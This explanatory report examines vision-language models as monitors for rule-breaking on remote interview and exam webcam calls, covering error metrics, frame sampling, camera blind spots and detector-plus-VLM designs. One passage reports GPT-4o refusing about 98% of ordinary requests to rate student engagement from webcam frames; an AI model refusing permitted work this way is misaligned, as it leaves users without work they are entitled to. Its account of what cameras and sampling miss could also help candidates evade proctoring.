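# The reliability of vision-language models as compliance monitors on live video calls

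## What a video compliance monitor does and how its errors are counted

A video compliance monitor is software that watches a video call and reports when someone on it appears to break a visual rule. Organisations set such rules for remote exams, interviews and home-based work, where no supervisor is in the room. For example, a candidate might do a half-hour job interview at home, in front of a laptop webcam, under the rule "no other person, no second screen, no documents". A violation is an actual breach of that rule, whether or not the camera shows it. An alert, which exam-proctoring products call a flag, is the monitor's report that a breach may have happened. Monitors sometimes miss violations and sometimes raise alerts when no violation has occurred, and anyone who relies on one needs to know how often each error happens.

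### From the camera to the alert

A webcam typically delivers about 30 images a second. Sending all of them to a large model would be slow and expensive, so the software keeps only some, for example one frame per second, which turns the half-hour interview into 1,800 still images. The software sends each image, with a written instruction, to a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The instruction might be "Is anyone other than the candidate visible? Answer Yes or No." If the model answers yes, ordinary code raises an alert, and a person looks at the frame and decides what to do.

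Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, built this pipeline for surveillance footage. Their system takes one frame per second, asks the model a short question about a crime ("Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?") and sorts the replies into Yes, No and Unclear. It alerts the reviewer only if the reply is Yes and a confidence score clears a cut-off. The score is an average of the probabilities the model gave to the words of its reply. It helps to rank frames for review, but a reviewer who sees 0.93 beside an alert could easily mistake it for the probability that a crime took place.

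Commercial exam software works in much the same way, whichever model it uses. TestInvite's *AI Proctoring Analysis* describes a product that analyses the recording after the session, by default at one frame every ten seconds. When a check flags something, the software samples the surrounding seconds more densely, discards one-frame glitches such as a blink or a compression artefact, and records how long the incident lasted. It uses the findings to give the whole session a traffic-light rating, and a human reviewer approves or declines each finding. A monitor that has to report during the call has far less time to re-examine what it flags.

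### Who uses it, and what the sellers publish

Remote exams are a familiar use of video monitoring. The University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts*, a guide to one proctoring service, rates the situations a proctor may encounter, with poor lighting as low risk and headphones or a second device in view as medium risk. HireVue's *Can you see yourself in the bottom left of your screen?* tells job candidates that the system may take random webcam screenshots during written and coding questions to check that nobody beside them is helping. It doesn't mention using AI to judge those images. In live interviews, people still do much of this checking themselves. Allwork.Space's *Employers Are Changing Job Interviews To Catch AI Cheating* (2026) reports that some employers ask candidates to move the camera around the room.

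Privacy International's *Teleperformance monitors workers with AI cameras* reports that in 2021 the call-centre company, which had about 380,000 employees, told some staff outside the UK that AI webcams in their homes would check for breaches of company rules and could alert managers in real time. Software can also use the webcam to check whether the right person is on the call. TestInvite compares the candidate's face with an ID photo taken at the start. If the organiser has uploaded a reference photo, it also compares that photo with the ID photo. An outdated picture or different lighting can cause a mismatch for an honest candidate.

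Sellers publish little about accuracy that a buyer could use. CheatProof.ai's page *AI Cheating Detection for Technical Interviews* advertises "Detection accuracy above 90%". The e-Assessment Association's *Talview secures patent for Alvy* gives 95% accuracy for deepfake and AI detection by Alvy, a proctoring agent, but this is a different task from noticing a second person or a sheet of notes. Talview's *Meet Alvy* claims 40% fewer false flags than rule-based proctoring, which could mean a fall from 50 false alerts per hundred calls to 30, or from 10 to 6. The same page says that Talview does not publish a detection rate, and it offers a pilot on the customer's own exams.

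### One hundred calls

Suppose the employer runs 100 interviews, and the candidate breaks the rule in 5 of them. The numbers below are invented, but a monitor that produced them could truthfully be called "95% accurate".

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No violation | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all calls in which a violation takes place, here 5%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of real violations that the monitor reports, 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of violation-free calls in which it raises no alert, 91 of 95, or about 96%. The false-positive rate is the share of violation-free calls in which it does raise an alert, 4 of 95, or about 4%. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real violations, 4 of 8, or 50%, so half of the alerts a reviewer opens will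 involve an innocent candidate.

Accuracy adds correct alerts to correct silences, here 4 and 91, for 95 right out of 100. A program that never raised an alert would also get 95 right while catching nobody, and it would score 99% if only one candidate in a hundred broke the rule. Precision also falls as violations become rarer, even if sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same, because more of the calls are clean and can trigger false alerts.

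Filling in the table correctly is hard because recordings don't show every violation. TestInvite lists a second device outside the frame as something its analysis cannot detect. If a tester builds the table by watching the recordings, a call with a phone hidden below the desk ends up in the "no violation" row, and the measured sensitivity comes out too high. Cavasin and colleagues labelled a frame positive when the activity was visually recognisable in it, which is a fair way to grade a model. But an employer who wants to know how many rule-breakers go undetected must also count the hidden ones.

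### A rule in words instead of a threshold

Older proctoring products use face detectors and object detectors, specialised vision models that mark the location of fixed categories such as person or phone. HackerRank's *Image Proctoring and Image Analysis*, written for companies that run hiring tests, lists four categories: several faces in one frame, different faces at different times, no face, and a static image in place of a live person. HackerRank's *Review Integrity Issues in Proctor Mode* adds mobile phones and tablets. The employer's "no documents" rule matches none of these, so covering it would take a detector trained to find documents, whereas a VLM needs one more sentence in its instruction. Talview markets this difference as "LLM-powered contextual analysis" against "fixed rule-based triggers", and says that the contextual analysis reduces false positives.

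An operator who uses a VLM instead of an object detector gives up direct control over the alert threshold. An object detector gives each thing it finds a score, and the operator chooses the score at which an alert goes out. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed violations. A VLM that answers yes or no also has a threshold, but nobody sets it directly, because it depends on the model and how the question is worded.

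*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), a test of fall detection on low-resolution thermal video, states that "The prompt is the operating point". Adding one policy sentence to the prompt lowered sensitivity in the laboratory from 83% to 69%. In an occupied home, the model detected all nine visible falls without the sentence and four with it, but the sentence also stopped the model from counting deliberate lie-downs as falls. Changing the model had an effect of similar size. With the same prompt, three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash (3.5, 3.7 and 3.8) detected 86%, 80% and 69% of the falls, and none raised a false alarm in the laboratory. An operator who lets the provider update the model therefore no longer knows the monitor's sensitivity, even if the prompt stays the same.

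Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, found larger swings between prompts on one-second surveillance clips. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and now dated model. With one prompt that gave a general definition of anomalous behaviour, it caught 4.69% of the anomalous clips at a precision of 90.48%. Listing the anomalies to look for, such as fighting and theft, raised sensitivity to 39.60% and lowered precision to 77.45%, but the same list attached to a longer, more detailed prompt reached a sensitivity of only 13.21%. Fights in a public space are very different from a sheet of paper on a desk, so these percentages are a poor guide to performance on webcam calls. Naming what to look for probably helps there too, so "Is another person, a second screen or a document visible?" is a safer question than "Is the candidate following the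 rules?"

The model that Yao and colleagues tested was heavily biased towards "nothing wrong". Other models are biased towards "yes". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) presents evidence that this yes-bias comes from how attention is distributed in a model's late layers. In one of the paper's examples, a model agreed that a picture showed a normal scene, even though its own explanation used the words "not typical". A model with this bias is more likely to raise false alerts if the employer asks "Is anyone else in the room?" and more likely to miss violations if the employer asks "Is the candidate alone?"

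A model that leans toward one answer in this way can still be good at telling the cases apart. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses signal detection theory to separate how well a judge can tell two things apart from the judge's criterion, meaning the tendency to give one answer rather than the other. The task was to judge whether a short German chat message was written by a person or an AI. Four commercial models labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, whatever the prompt. Yet when Claude Opus 4.6 also rated its confidence, the ratings ranked an AI message above a human one in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt. The ratings therefore preserved much of the information that was lost in the plain answers. If the same holds for images, which is not certain, asking the VLM for a rating instead of a yes or no would again let the operator adjust the threshold for flagging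 a violation.

A score cut-off for a vision-language model would need resetting every time the prompt's wording changed. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) examines object detectors that take their categories as text, a design between conventional detectors and vision-language models, and reports that the same object can score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. Training a conventional detector on the target domain shapes its range of scores, and the operator can tune a cut-off to that range.

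Buyers therefore have reason to be suspicious of reported reductions in false alerts, since anything that makes a model flag less often will reduce them. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms on construction sites, applies a sensible test. It plots the sensitivity and specificity that the unmodified score gives at each threshold, then counts a change to the system as an improvement only if it gives higher specificity than that curve at the same sensitivity. Talview's 40% reduction in false flags can't be judged this way because the company does not publish its detection rate.

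### Frames, events and calls

The table of 100 calls counted each call once, but research papers often count frames, which can give very different results for the same monitor. Cavasin and colleagues report enough data to compare the two methods. They labelled 5,909 frames from crime videos by hand, and separately ran 50 ordinary videos in which any yes from the model was a false alert. In the last column below, a check means asking the model about one ordinary video, using one crime category and one wording of the question.

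| Model | Sensitivity per frame (crime videos) | False-positive rate per frame (crime videos) | Frames flagged (ordinary videos) | Checks with at least one flag (ordinary videos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% | 39% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% | 62% |

These are small open models from 2023 to 2025, far behind current ones, and the footage comes from surveillance cameras, so their error rates don't predict those of a webcam monitor. But the results do show that a false-positive rate depends on the clean frames used to measure it. Qwen2.5-VL wrongly flagged 6% of the clean frames in crime videos and 0.07% of the frames in ordinary ones, possibly in part because the moments around a robbery look a lot like a robbery. Similarly, a monitor tested on empty, tidy rooms will look better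 than it does in rooms with bookshelves and coats on doors.

A tiny error rate per frame also adds up over a call. At 0.07%, the 1,800 frames of the half-hour interview would yield 1.3 false flags on average. If each frame had an independent probability *f* of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* frames would be 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which comes to 72% here. Real errors cluster, because the same coat on the same door can cause false flags for minutes, so fewer calls have false flags but those calls have more of them. The share of calls affected can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone and has to be counted directly.

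Checking many frames makes the monitor more likely to catch a long event. If a flatmate stands in the room for 40 seconds and the model detects them in 10 of the 40 frames, its sensitivity per frame is only 25%, but the monitor has still caught the event. If a sheet of notes is visible for two seconds, the model has only two frames in which to detect it.

Counting by event suits a live monitor because each intrusion needs only one alert. But the "non-events" in a quiet half-hour can't be counted, so there is no denominator for a false-positive rate, and researchers report false alerts per hour or per day instead. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, two conventionally trained detectors caught more of the visible falls at home than the VLM, but they raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms per 24 hours of ordinary life. The VLM raised none in 76 hours. At the detectors' rates, a half-hour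 call would average 0.3 to 0.5 false alerts.

To get a figure per call, the designer must also decide how to combine findings into a verdict. The simplest rule is to flag the whole call if any frame is flagged, which catches the most violations but also flags the most innocent people. TestInvite uses a points score in which each repeat of a signal counts for less, so forty "looked away" findings caused by bad lighting do not turn a session red by themselves. However, it treats a second person as strong evidence, and any unreviewed strong finding keeps the session at yellow or worse. A false sighting of a second person that survives the re-check is therefore enough to mark an honest candidate "Suspicious" until a reviewer declines the finding.

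## Setting the rule, the camera view and the frame rate

The employer's rule forbids anyone else in the room, but a webcam shows only part of the room. A reviewer or a model can tell whether a second person is visible in a frame, but can't tell from a frame with one face whether the candidate is alone. The employer therefore needs two versions of the rule, one for the candidate ("nobody else may be in the room") and one for the monitor ("is a second person visible?"). A call without alerts indicates only that no second person was visible.

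### Turning the rule into questions about the picture

Shops have a similar problem, because a camera can't show an intention to steal. Yagersew (2026), in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, built a monitor whose prompt lists visible actions, such as pocketing an item or tucking it under clothing, in place of the question "is this person stealing?" On 169 staged clips, the model flagged 51 of the 86 thefts and 6 of the 83 normal visits.

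A list like this catches only what is on it. *Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to list possible anomalies for two sets of surveillance video, then matched events against the list. This found 27% of the anomalies in one set and 22% in the other. The employer's task is easier because it forbids three known things, while nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong in a public space. A looser rule, such as "no outside help", would be harder to check, because someone would first have to work out what help looks like on camera.

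The model also needs an "unclear" answer for frames it can't classify. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026) describes a system in which the model marks each worker's helmet, vest and gloves as present, absent or unclear. If a call monitor allows only yes and no, the model has to give one of those answers even when a frame is too dark to judge. With a third answer, the software can ask the candidate to switch on a light after a run of unclear frames.

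Before the first call, the employer needs to decide how the model should treat some ordinary scenes, such as a face on a poster. *Enhancing Border Security and Countering Terrorism Through Computer Vision* (2023) tested a face detector on surveillance images and reported false positives only when someone wore clothing with a face printed on it. Posters are likely to cause the same error, so the prompt should tell the model to ignore printed faces. It shouldn't exempt faces on screens, because a television is a second screen and a face on a tablet may belong to someone who is supplying answers.

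Reflections are harder for models to interpret. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv et al., 2026) tested 40 models on counting things in photographs with mirrors and glass. In one photograph, five cats are visible but only four exist, because one also appears in a mirror. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question about a scene correctly in 13% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3%, compared with 96% for people. These scenes are much harder than a webcam frame, with about eleven appearances to count on average and seven questions to get right. But *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo et al., 2026) found that ten models also misjudged whether a single object was in front of the camera or in a mirror, even with the mirror's outline marked.

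A monitor could therefore report the candidate's own reflection as a second person. Telling it to ignore reflections would be a mistake, since a mirror behind the candidate may be the only thing that shows a helper standing behind the laptop. Lu and colleagues got markedly better results by asking the model related questions together, which suggests using one prompt to ask how many people appear, how many are reflections, and how many separate people that leaves. Having the candidate cover the mirror is simpler.

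If a child crosses an open doorway, an alert for a second person is correct, but whether the candidate has broken the rule depends on how the employer wrote it. ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate school admission test, requires in *Your At Home Testing* that nobody else enters the room. It also wants the doors closed and the room's door in view of the proctor. A closed door helps a monitor too, because it is easy to see when the door opens. An employer who doesn't mind interruptions can have the code delay the alert until the person has been visible for ten seconds, but it will then miss a helper who is visible for less time than that.

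A monitor that is switched off breaks a rule against having a second screen, but not a rule against using one. The webcam may show only the back or edge of the screen, which looks the same on or off, so "Is any other screen visible, on or off?" is the better question. The equipment check in ETS's *At Home Testing Support*, which runs on the candidate's computer, counts monitors and prompts candidates to disconnect or disable any extra ones. It catches a connected monitor outside the camera's view but misses a tablet or an unplugged monitor on the desk.

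A paper rule is easier for the model to check if permitted paper looks different from forbidden paper. ETS bans ordinary note paper but allows a small whiteboard or one sheet inside a transparent protector, with an erasable marker. An employer could adopt the same rule and ask the model, "Is any paper visible other than one sheet in a clear sleeve?" The webcam will rarely show the writing clearly enough to distinguish notes made during the call from notes prepared beforehand, so the candidate should hold up both sides of the sheet at the start.

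Some forbidden devices are hard to recognise even in full view. Han (2026), in *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating*, reports that large test-centre companies inspect candidates' eyewear in person, but that it is unclear whether current checks can reliably detect AI-enabled glasses. A webcam gives a much worse view of the glasses than an in-person inspection does.

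### What the camera leaves out

A laptop webcam shows the candidate's face and shoulders and some of the room behind. It usually doesn't show the candidate's lap, most of the desk, the wall behind the laptop or the corners to either side. A phone held on the knee doesn't appear in the image, so no model can detect it.

For any type of violation, the monitor's sensitivity is the share of violations visible on camera multiplied by the share of visible violations that the model recognises. Suppose half of the candidates who consult a phone hold it in view of the webcam, and the model recognises 80% of the visible phones. The monitor then catches 40% of the phone users. A model that recognises 90% would raise this to 45%, while a camera angle that shows three-quarters of the phones would raise it to 60% with the old model. These figures are invented, but an employer with a poor camera view should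 probably fix the view before paying for a better model.

A room scan is one way to widen the view. In ETS's *Your At Home Test Day*, the proctor asks the test-taker to turn the computer's camera through 360 degrees, including the tabletop, and to show the computer screen with a hand mirror or a phone. This can reveal notes on the wall behind the laptop, but not a helper who comes in later or a phone that is later taken out of a pocket. Scans are also intrusive. GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?* reports that in 2022 a US federal judge ruled, in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State*, that a mandatory room scan violated the Fourth Amendment. The amendment restrains public bodies such as state universities, not private employers, but an employer should still take legal advice before requiring a scan of someone's bedroom.

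ETS now requires at-home GRE test takers to use a smartphone or tablet as a second camera throughout the call, to give the proctor a view from a different angle. Magoosh, a test-preparation company, dates the requirement to January 5, 2026. ETS suggests placing the device about an arm's length to the left or right, so that it shows the computer, keyboard, mouse, and the test taker's hands and side profile. If the device disconnects, the proctor pauses the exam. The English test CAEL also requires a second camera for online sittings from September 4, 2026 (CAEL, 2026).

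This view shows much of what the webcam misses, especially the hands and the desk, but not the far side of the candidate's body or the part of the room behind the phone. The announcements don't include a figure for how many more violations the extra camera catches, and a human proctor watches every at-home GRE, so the requirement isn't evidence that a VLM would use the extra view well.

A second camera also complicates automated monitoring. The phone that serves as the camera may appear in the webcam picture, so the prompt has to exempt it without exempting other phones. The software has twice as many frames to check. Some candidates won't have the second view, so the operator needs separate error rates for calls with one camera and calls with two. Meazure Learning's *Product Release Notes* (2026), for example, describe an option that lets test-takers with certain approved accommodations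 sit the exam without the second camera.

### Gaze and nervousness as substitutes

Much happens out of the webcam's view, but the candidate's behaviour may hint at it. Someone who reads notes beside the laptop has to look sideways, and the webcam shows their eyes. ETS lists "Looking away from the screen" among the behaviours that can invalidate a test.

*Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a university course that used a VLM, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, to check students' Zoom recordings after the assessment. The model marked long absences from the camera and sustained shifts of gaze, and reviewers then watched about one minute of extracts instead of an hour of video. The paper names natural movement, lighting and camera position as possible causes of false positives. People also look away to think, and a shift of gaze doesn't show what the candidate was looking at.

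Nervousness is even weaker evidence. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell lies from truthful statements, a task on which earlier research cited in the paper puts people's accuracy at about 54%. The test used 121 clips from courtrooms and 320 clips of volunteers who lied or told the truth on instruction. About half of the clips in each set were deceptive, so guessing would score 50%. Given the video alone, two open VLMs from 2024 scored between 50% and 52%. One of them got exactly half of the volunteer clips right with an F1 score of 33%, as expected from a model that gives every clip the same answer.

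A conventional network trained on the video scored much higher on the courtroom recordings, at 82%, but the same design scored only 54% when trained and tested on the volunteers. The courtroom result may reflect quirks of a small set of recordings more than visible signs of lying. Newer VLMs might beat the 2024 ones, but if people manage only 54%, the video may contain few visible signs of lying to detect.

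Lying in court also differs from hiding a sheet of notes. But if a monitor could spot nervous rule-breakers as well as people spot liars, and was right 54% of the time about both rule-breakers and honest candidates, it would flag about 3 of the 5 rule-breakers and 44 of the 95 honest candidates in the employer's 100 interviews.

A visible phone is much stronger evidence than gaze because a candidate who has followed the instructions has no phone in view. Gaze is still useful for deciding what to check next. If the candidate keeps looking to the left, the software can take more frames or prompt the candidate to show the left side of the desk, and send an alert only if something forbidden appears.

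### How often to take a frame

The monitor can miss even an object in full view if the object appears only between two frames. Suppose the software takes a frame every *D* seconds and an event lasts *d* seconds, with *d* shorter than *D*. If the event is equally likely to begin at any point between frames, the wait until the next frame is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *D* seconds. A frame captures the event only if that wait is shorter than *d*, which has probability *d*/*D*.

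When the monitor samples one frame every 5 seconds, a sheet of notes visible for 2 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame. If the model recognises the notes in 80% of such frames, the monitor catches them 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other intervals.

| Time between frames | Frames in a half-hour call | 2-second event lands in a frame | Monitor catches it |
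|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,800 | 100% | 80–96% |
| 2 seconds | 900 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 seconds | 360 | 40% | 32% |
| 10 seconds | 180 | 20% | 16% |

The first row has a range because the event appears in two frames. If the model's errors on the two frames are independent, it misses the event in both 4% of the time. If whatever hides the notes in one frame also hides them in the other, the second frame doesn't improve the chance of detection.

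Denser sampling around a finding, as in TestInvite's product, can't catch an event that fell between frames, because there is no finding to sample around. The monitor is more likely to catch an event that repeats. With 5-second sampling, it has a 32% chance of catching the notes each time a candidate brings them out. If the candidate does so five separate times and the chances are independent, the monitor catches the notes at least once about 85% of the time.

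Sparse sampling may explain many of the thefts that Yagersew's shop monitor missed. The test used five evenly spaced frames per clip, and for some of the missed thefts, the model's description suggested that the frames didn't show the concealment. Yagersew expects higher sensitivity in live use, where the system picks frames around a suspicious movement, but hasn't measured it.

Waiting for confirmation can help reduce false alarms, but it makes short events harder to catch. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that a series of filters, including confirmation over time, cut the false-alarm rate of a fire and smoke detector from 52% to 4%. Fires last long enough to be confirmed this way, but events on a call may not. If a call monitor takes one frame per second and waits for three positive frames in a row, it will miss every event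 shorter than 2 seconds, and only events of 3 seconds or more are certain to appear in three frames. The employer should decide the shortest event that matters, then choose the frame interval and the confirmation rule together.

The real interval may also differ from the one in the settings. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Realtime-Bench* that live video models usually work from one or two frames a second, and most of the models they tested took more than a second to respond. In their tests of games and web tasks, models skipped frames that arrived while they were busy. If a call monitor handles one frame at a time and each takes 4 seconds, *D* is 4, even if the settings specify a shorter interval. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) describes a system that queues at most two events for its language model and silently drops any others while the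 queue is full. An operator should log which frames the model processed and calculate *D* from those.

### Detector, VLM or both

Using an object detector alone takes the least computing power. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, a detector processed frames about twenty times as fast as a small VLM, so it can check every second of a call on modest hardware. However, it can only recognize a fixed list of categories. The detector in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* uses the 80 categories of COCO, a standard image collection, which include people, phones, laptops and books but not loose sheets of paper. The operator also can't tell it to ignore posters. A detector alone suits a rule such as "no second person and no phone" in a room with bare walls.

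A VLM on its own can cover all three of the employer's prohibitions and the exceptions, such as the sheet in the clear sleeve. However, it is slower, its threshold shifts with the wording of the prompt, and it may overlook small things beside a large one. Zheng and colleagues show a street scene in which a model focused on a prominent car and a stop sign and missed a distant car driving the wrong way. In a webcam frame, the candidate's face is the prominent object, and the model could also miss the corner of a phone at the edge. The street scene is a single example from a small 2025 model, so it doesn't show how often current models make this mistake.

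The combined design runs the detector on every frame and sends only the doubtful ones to the VLM. Sriram and colleagues set their detector's threshold very low, at 0.15, so that it misses little, and use the VLM to reject the false positives. They report a 12% gain in precision, but that figure comes from an informal review of 12 videos that compared two ways of prompting the VLM, so it doesn't show how much the VLM adds to the detector.

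The detector saves more compute when it passes fewer frames to the VLM. If checking a frame takes 1 unit of compute with the detector and 20 with the VLM, and the detector passes on 5% of frames, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per frame, a tenth of what the VLM alone would use. If a coat on a door keeps triggering the detector and half of the frames go through, the average rises to 11. Yagersew limits this by capping VLM calls at ten a minute and pausing between calls about the same person.

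False alerts fall because both stages have to flag a clean frame by mistake to produce one. If the detector forwards 10% of clean frames and the VLM wrongly confirms a tenth of those, only 1% of clean frames produce an alert. But violations also have to get through both stages. Zheng and colleagues require their first stage to keep more than 95% of anomalies. If a detector forwards 95% of the frames that show a violation and the VLM confirms 80% of those, the combined sensitivity per frame is 76%, slightly below the 80% the VLM might have reached alone. Sensitivity could be close to zero for a sheet of paper, because this detector has no category for it.

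Filters based on movement can also miss violations. Zheng and colleagues found that they could discard every static frame from two surveillance collections and still keep more than 99.8% of the anomalies, because fights and accidents involve motion. A page of notes taped beside the webcam doesn't move, so the same filter could discard the frames that show it.

For its interviews, the employer could reasonably use the combined design to check for people and phones, and also send the VLM a full frame every 30 seconds, whatever the detector reports, to check for papers and extra screens. That adds only 60 VLM calls per interview. It works for objects that stay in place for minutes, but a sheet of paper visible for 2 seconds would appear in one of those frames only 7% of the time. If such brief appearances matter, the employer has to pay for more frequent VLM checks or train a detector to recognise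 paper.

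## Recognising people, screens and documents in a frame

No published test appears to measure how accurately general VLMs answer the employer's three questions on webcam calls. Researchers have tested older detectors on webcam interviews, and current VLMs on small objects in large photographs. These results help show what makes a model fail and which of the three questions is hardest, but the employer can't use them to predict how many rule-breakers its monitor will catch.

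### The nearest tests on webcam footage

The study closest to the employer's situation is *Cheating Detection Pipeline for Online Interviews and Exams* (Özgen, Öztürk and Bayraktar, 2021). Its 28 participants recorded 43 interview videos of 10 to 25 minutes. Most participants broke a rule on purpose, by bringing in another person, using a phone or laptop, or leaving the room. The pipeline ran face, body and device detectors on three frames a second, each reduced to a width of 400 pixels.

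| Violation | Seconds of violation detected | Sensitivity per video | Precision per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 32% | 86% | 55% |
| Phone or laptop | 39% | 83% | 100% |

The first column comes closest to measuring accuracy on a single frame. The detectors missed the other person about two-thirds of the time they were in view, but still flagged most of the videos in which another person appeared, because one detection per video was enough. This also meant that a single false detection could flag an innocent candidate. Nearly half of the videos flagged for another person didn't contain one, mainly because the software failed to recognise the candidate's own face. A VLM that only counts people doesn't have to match faces, so it should avoid this mistake.

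These figures probably overstate the detectors' accuracy, since the team seems to have tuned the thresholds on the same videos. The team also labelled only phones that were at least partly visible, so the sensitivity figure excludes fully hidden ones. The system didn't check for paper.

Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, tested whether five general VLMs, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could rate a student's engagement from 0 to 3 using single webcam frames. None of the models rated more than 39% of 300 frames correctly. Because engagement is a state of mind, a model that rates it poorly may still recognise a visible object such as a phone.

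In the same study, GPT-4o refused about 98% of requests when the prompt told it to describe the student's expression before giving a rating. The test software recorded each refusal as a rating of 2, which happened to be the most common correct answer. A call monitor with a similar fallback could log hundreds of refusals as clean frames, so it should record them as "unclear" instead. With some randomness switched on, GPT-4o gave the same rating in all three runs for only 68% of the images. An operator should turn the randomness down before measuring anything.

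*Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* describes a course that used Qwen-2.5-VL-72B to check Zoom recordings. This is the closest example of a general VLM used as a monitor in practice, but the paper covers only one make-up assessment and gives no error rates.

### One person or two

VLMs count poorly, but mostly when there are more objects than this rule requires them to count. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier evaluations as showing that the models recognise objects well but start to miscount when there are more than about five.

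Low scores on counting benchmarks may not reflect how well current models count people on a video call. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), twenty people and a range of models counted objects in the same ten frames from each video. People gave the exact number 90.8% of the time, and the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and LLaVA-Video-7B, did so 26.9% of the time. But the benchmark spread its videos evenly over 26 different counts, so few resemble a room with one or two people. The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) puts counting accuracy at 49.1% for GPT-5 and 57.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that refer to several images at once. Both models are now old. *PhysCount* tested newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but on crowded scenes with mirrors.

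A current VLM should easily recognise a second person who faces the camera. It is harder for the model to recognise a person when only part of them is visible, such as a shoulder at the edge of the frame or a hand passing a note. The prompt should therefore ask about "any part of another person", and a test of the monitor should include such frames.

Face detectors are a weak substitute when a monitor needs to count people, because they miss anyone with their back to the camera. In *iExam*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested two detectors on a two-hour Zoom exam that showed many students in a grid. On 50 sampled frames, the better one found about 90% of the faces and coped with tilted heads. The other, an older method, failed when a student sat too close to the webcam. One exam is a small sample, and a face in a small grid cell is harder to find than the face of a candidate who has the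 whole frame.

### Small objects and lost detail

A phone at the edge of the desk may cover only a few dozen pixels. VLMs divide an image into square patches and turn them into tokens, the units the model processes. A patch is 28 pixels wide in Claude models and 32 in OpenAI's and Qwen's. Each service limits the tokens per image, so it may shrink a large image before the model receives it, which leaves fewer patches for each object.

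In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven models on 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in everyday, satellite and surveillance pictures. They compared three ways of sending each picture. The first was to send it whole, and the second was to send an overview with four or nine enlarged tiles. In the third, the "two-step zoom", the model first named the region it needed and then received that region cut from the original.

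| Model | Whole picture | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.5% | not tested | not tested |

These are recent models, but the test left out the vendors' largest ones. OpenAI's models scored low on whole pictures because the service rejected 215 pictures as too big, and the test counted each rejection as a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% on the pictures the service accepted.

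A webcam frame is much smaller than most of these pictures. At 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, it needs 2,691 Claude patches (69 × 39), which is under the limit of 4,784, so a current Claude model receives it at full size. OpenAI's default setting doesn't shrink it either. However, tiles also helped with pictures that Claude received at full size, adding 12.2 percentage points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole picture. In the everyday scenes, half of the objects were more than 36 pixels across, which is large enough to recognise, and tiles still raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 8 to 18 points.

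Tiling every frame would be expensive for the employer, but tiling only the full frame that the VLM checks every 30 seconds for papers and screens would not. An overview and four tiles make five images per check, or 300 for the whole interview. The two-step zoom is cheaper but suits this job less well. The test questions named an object in the picture, so the model had a specific target to look for. A monitor has to check whether there is a phone anywhere in the frame, and if it overlooks the phone at first, it can't identify the region to zoom in on.

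Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, provide a way to estimate in advance whether an object is too small. They define *S* as the width of the object in patches:

*S* = *m* × *s* / *t*

Here *m* is the object's size in the original image (the square root of its width times its height, in pixels), *s* is the factor by which the image is scaled, and *t* is the width of a patch. A phone covering 40 × 80 pixels has *m* = 57. If the model receives the image at full size and uses 32-pixel patches, the phone has *S* = 1.8. If a weak connection reduces the video from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, *S* drops to 0.6.

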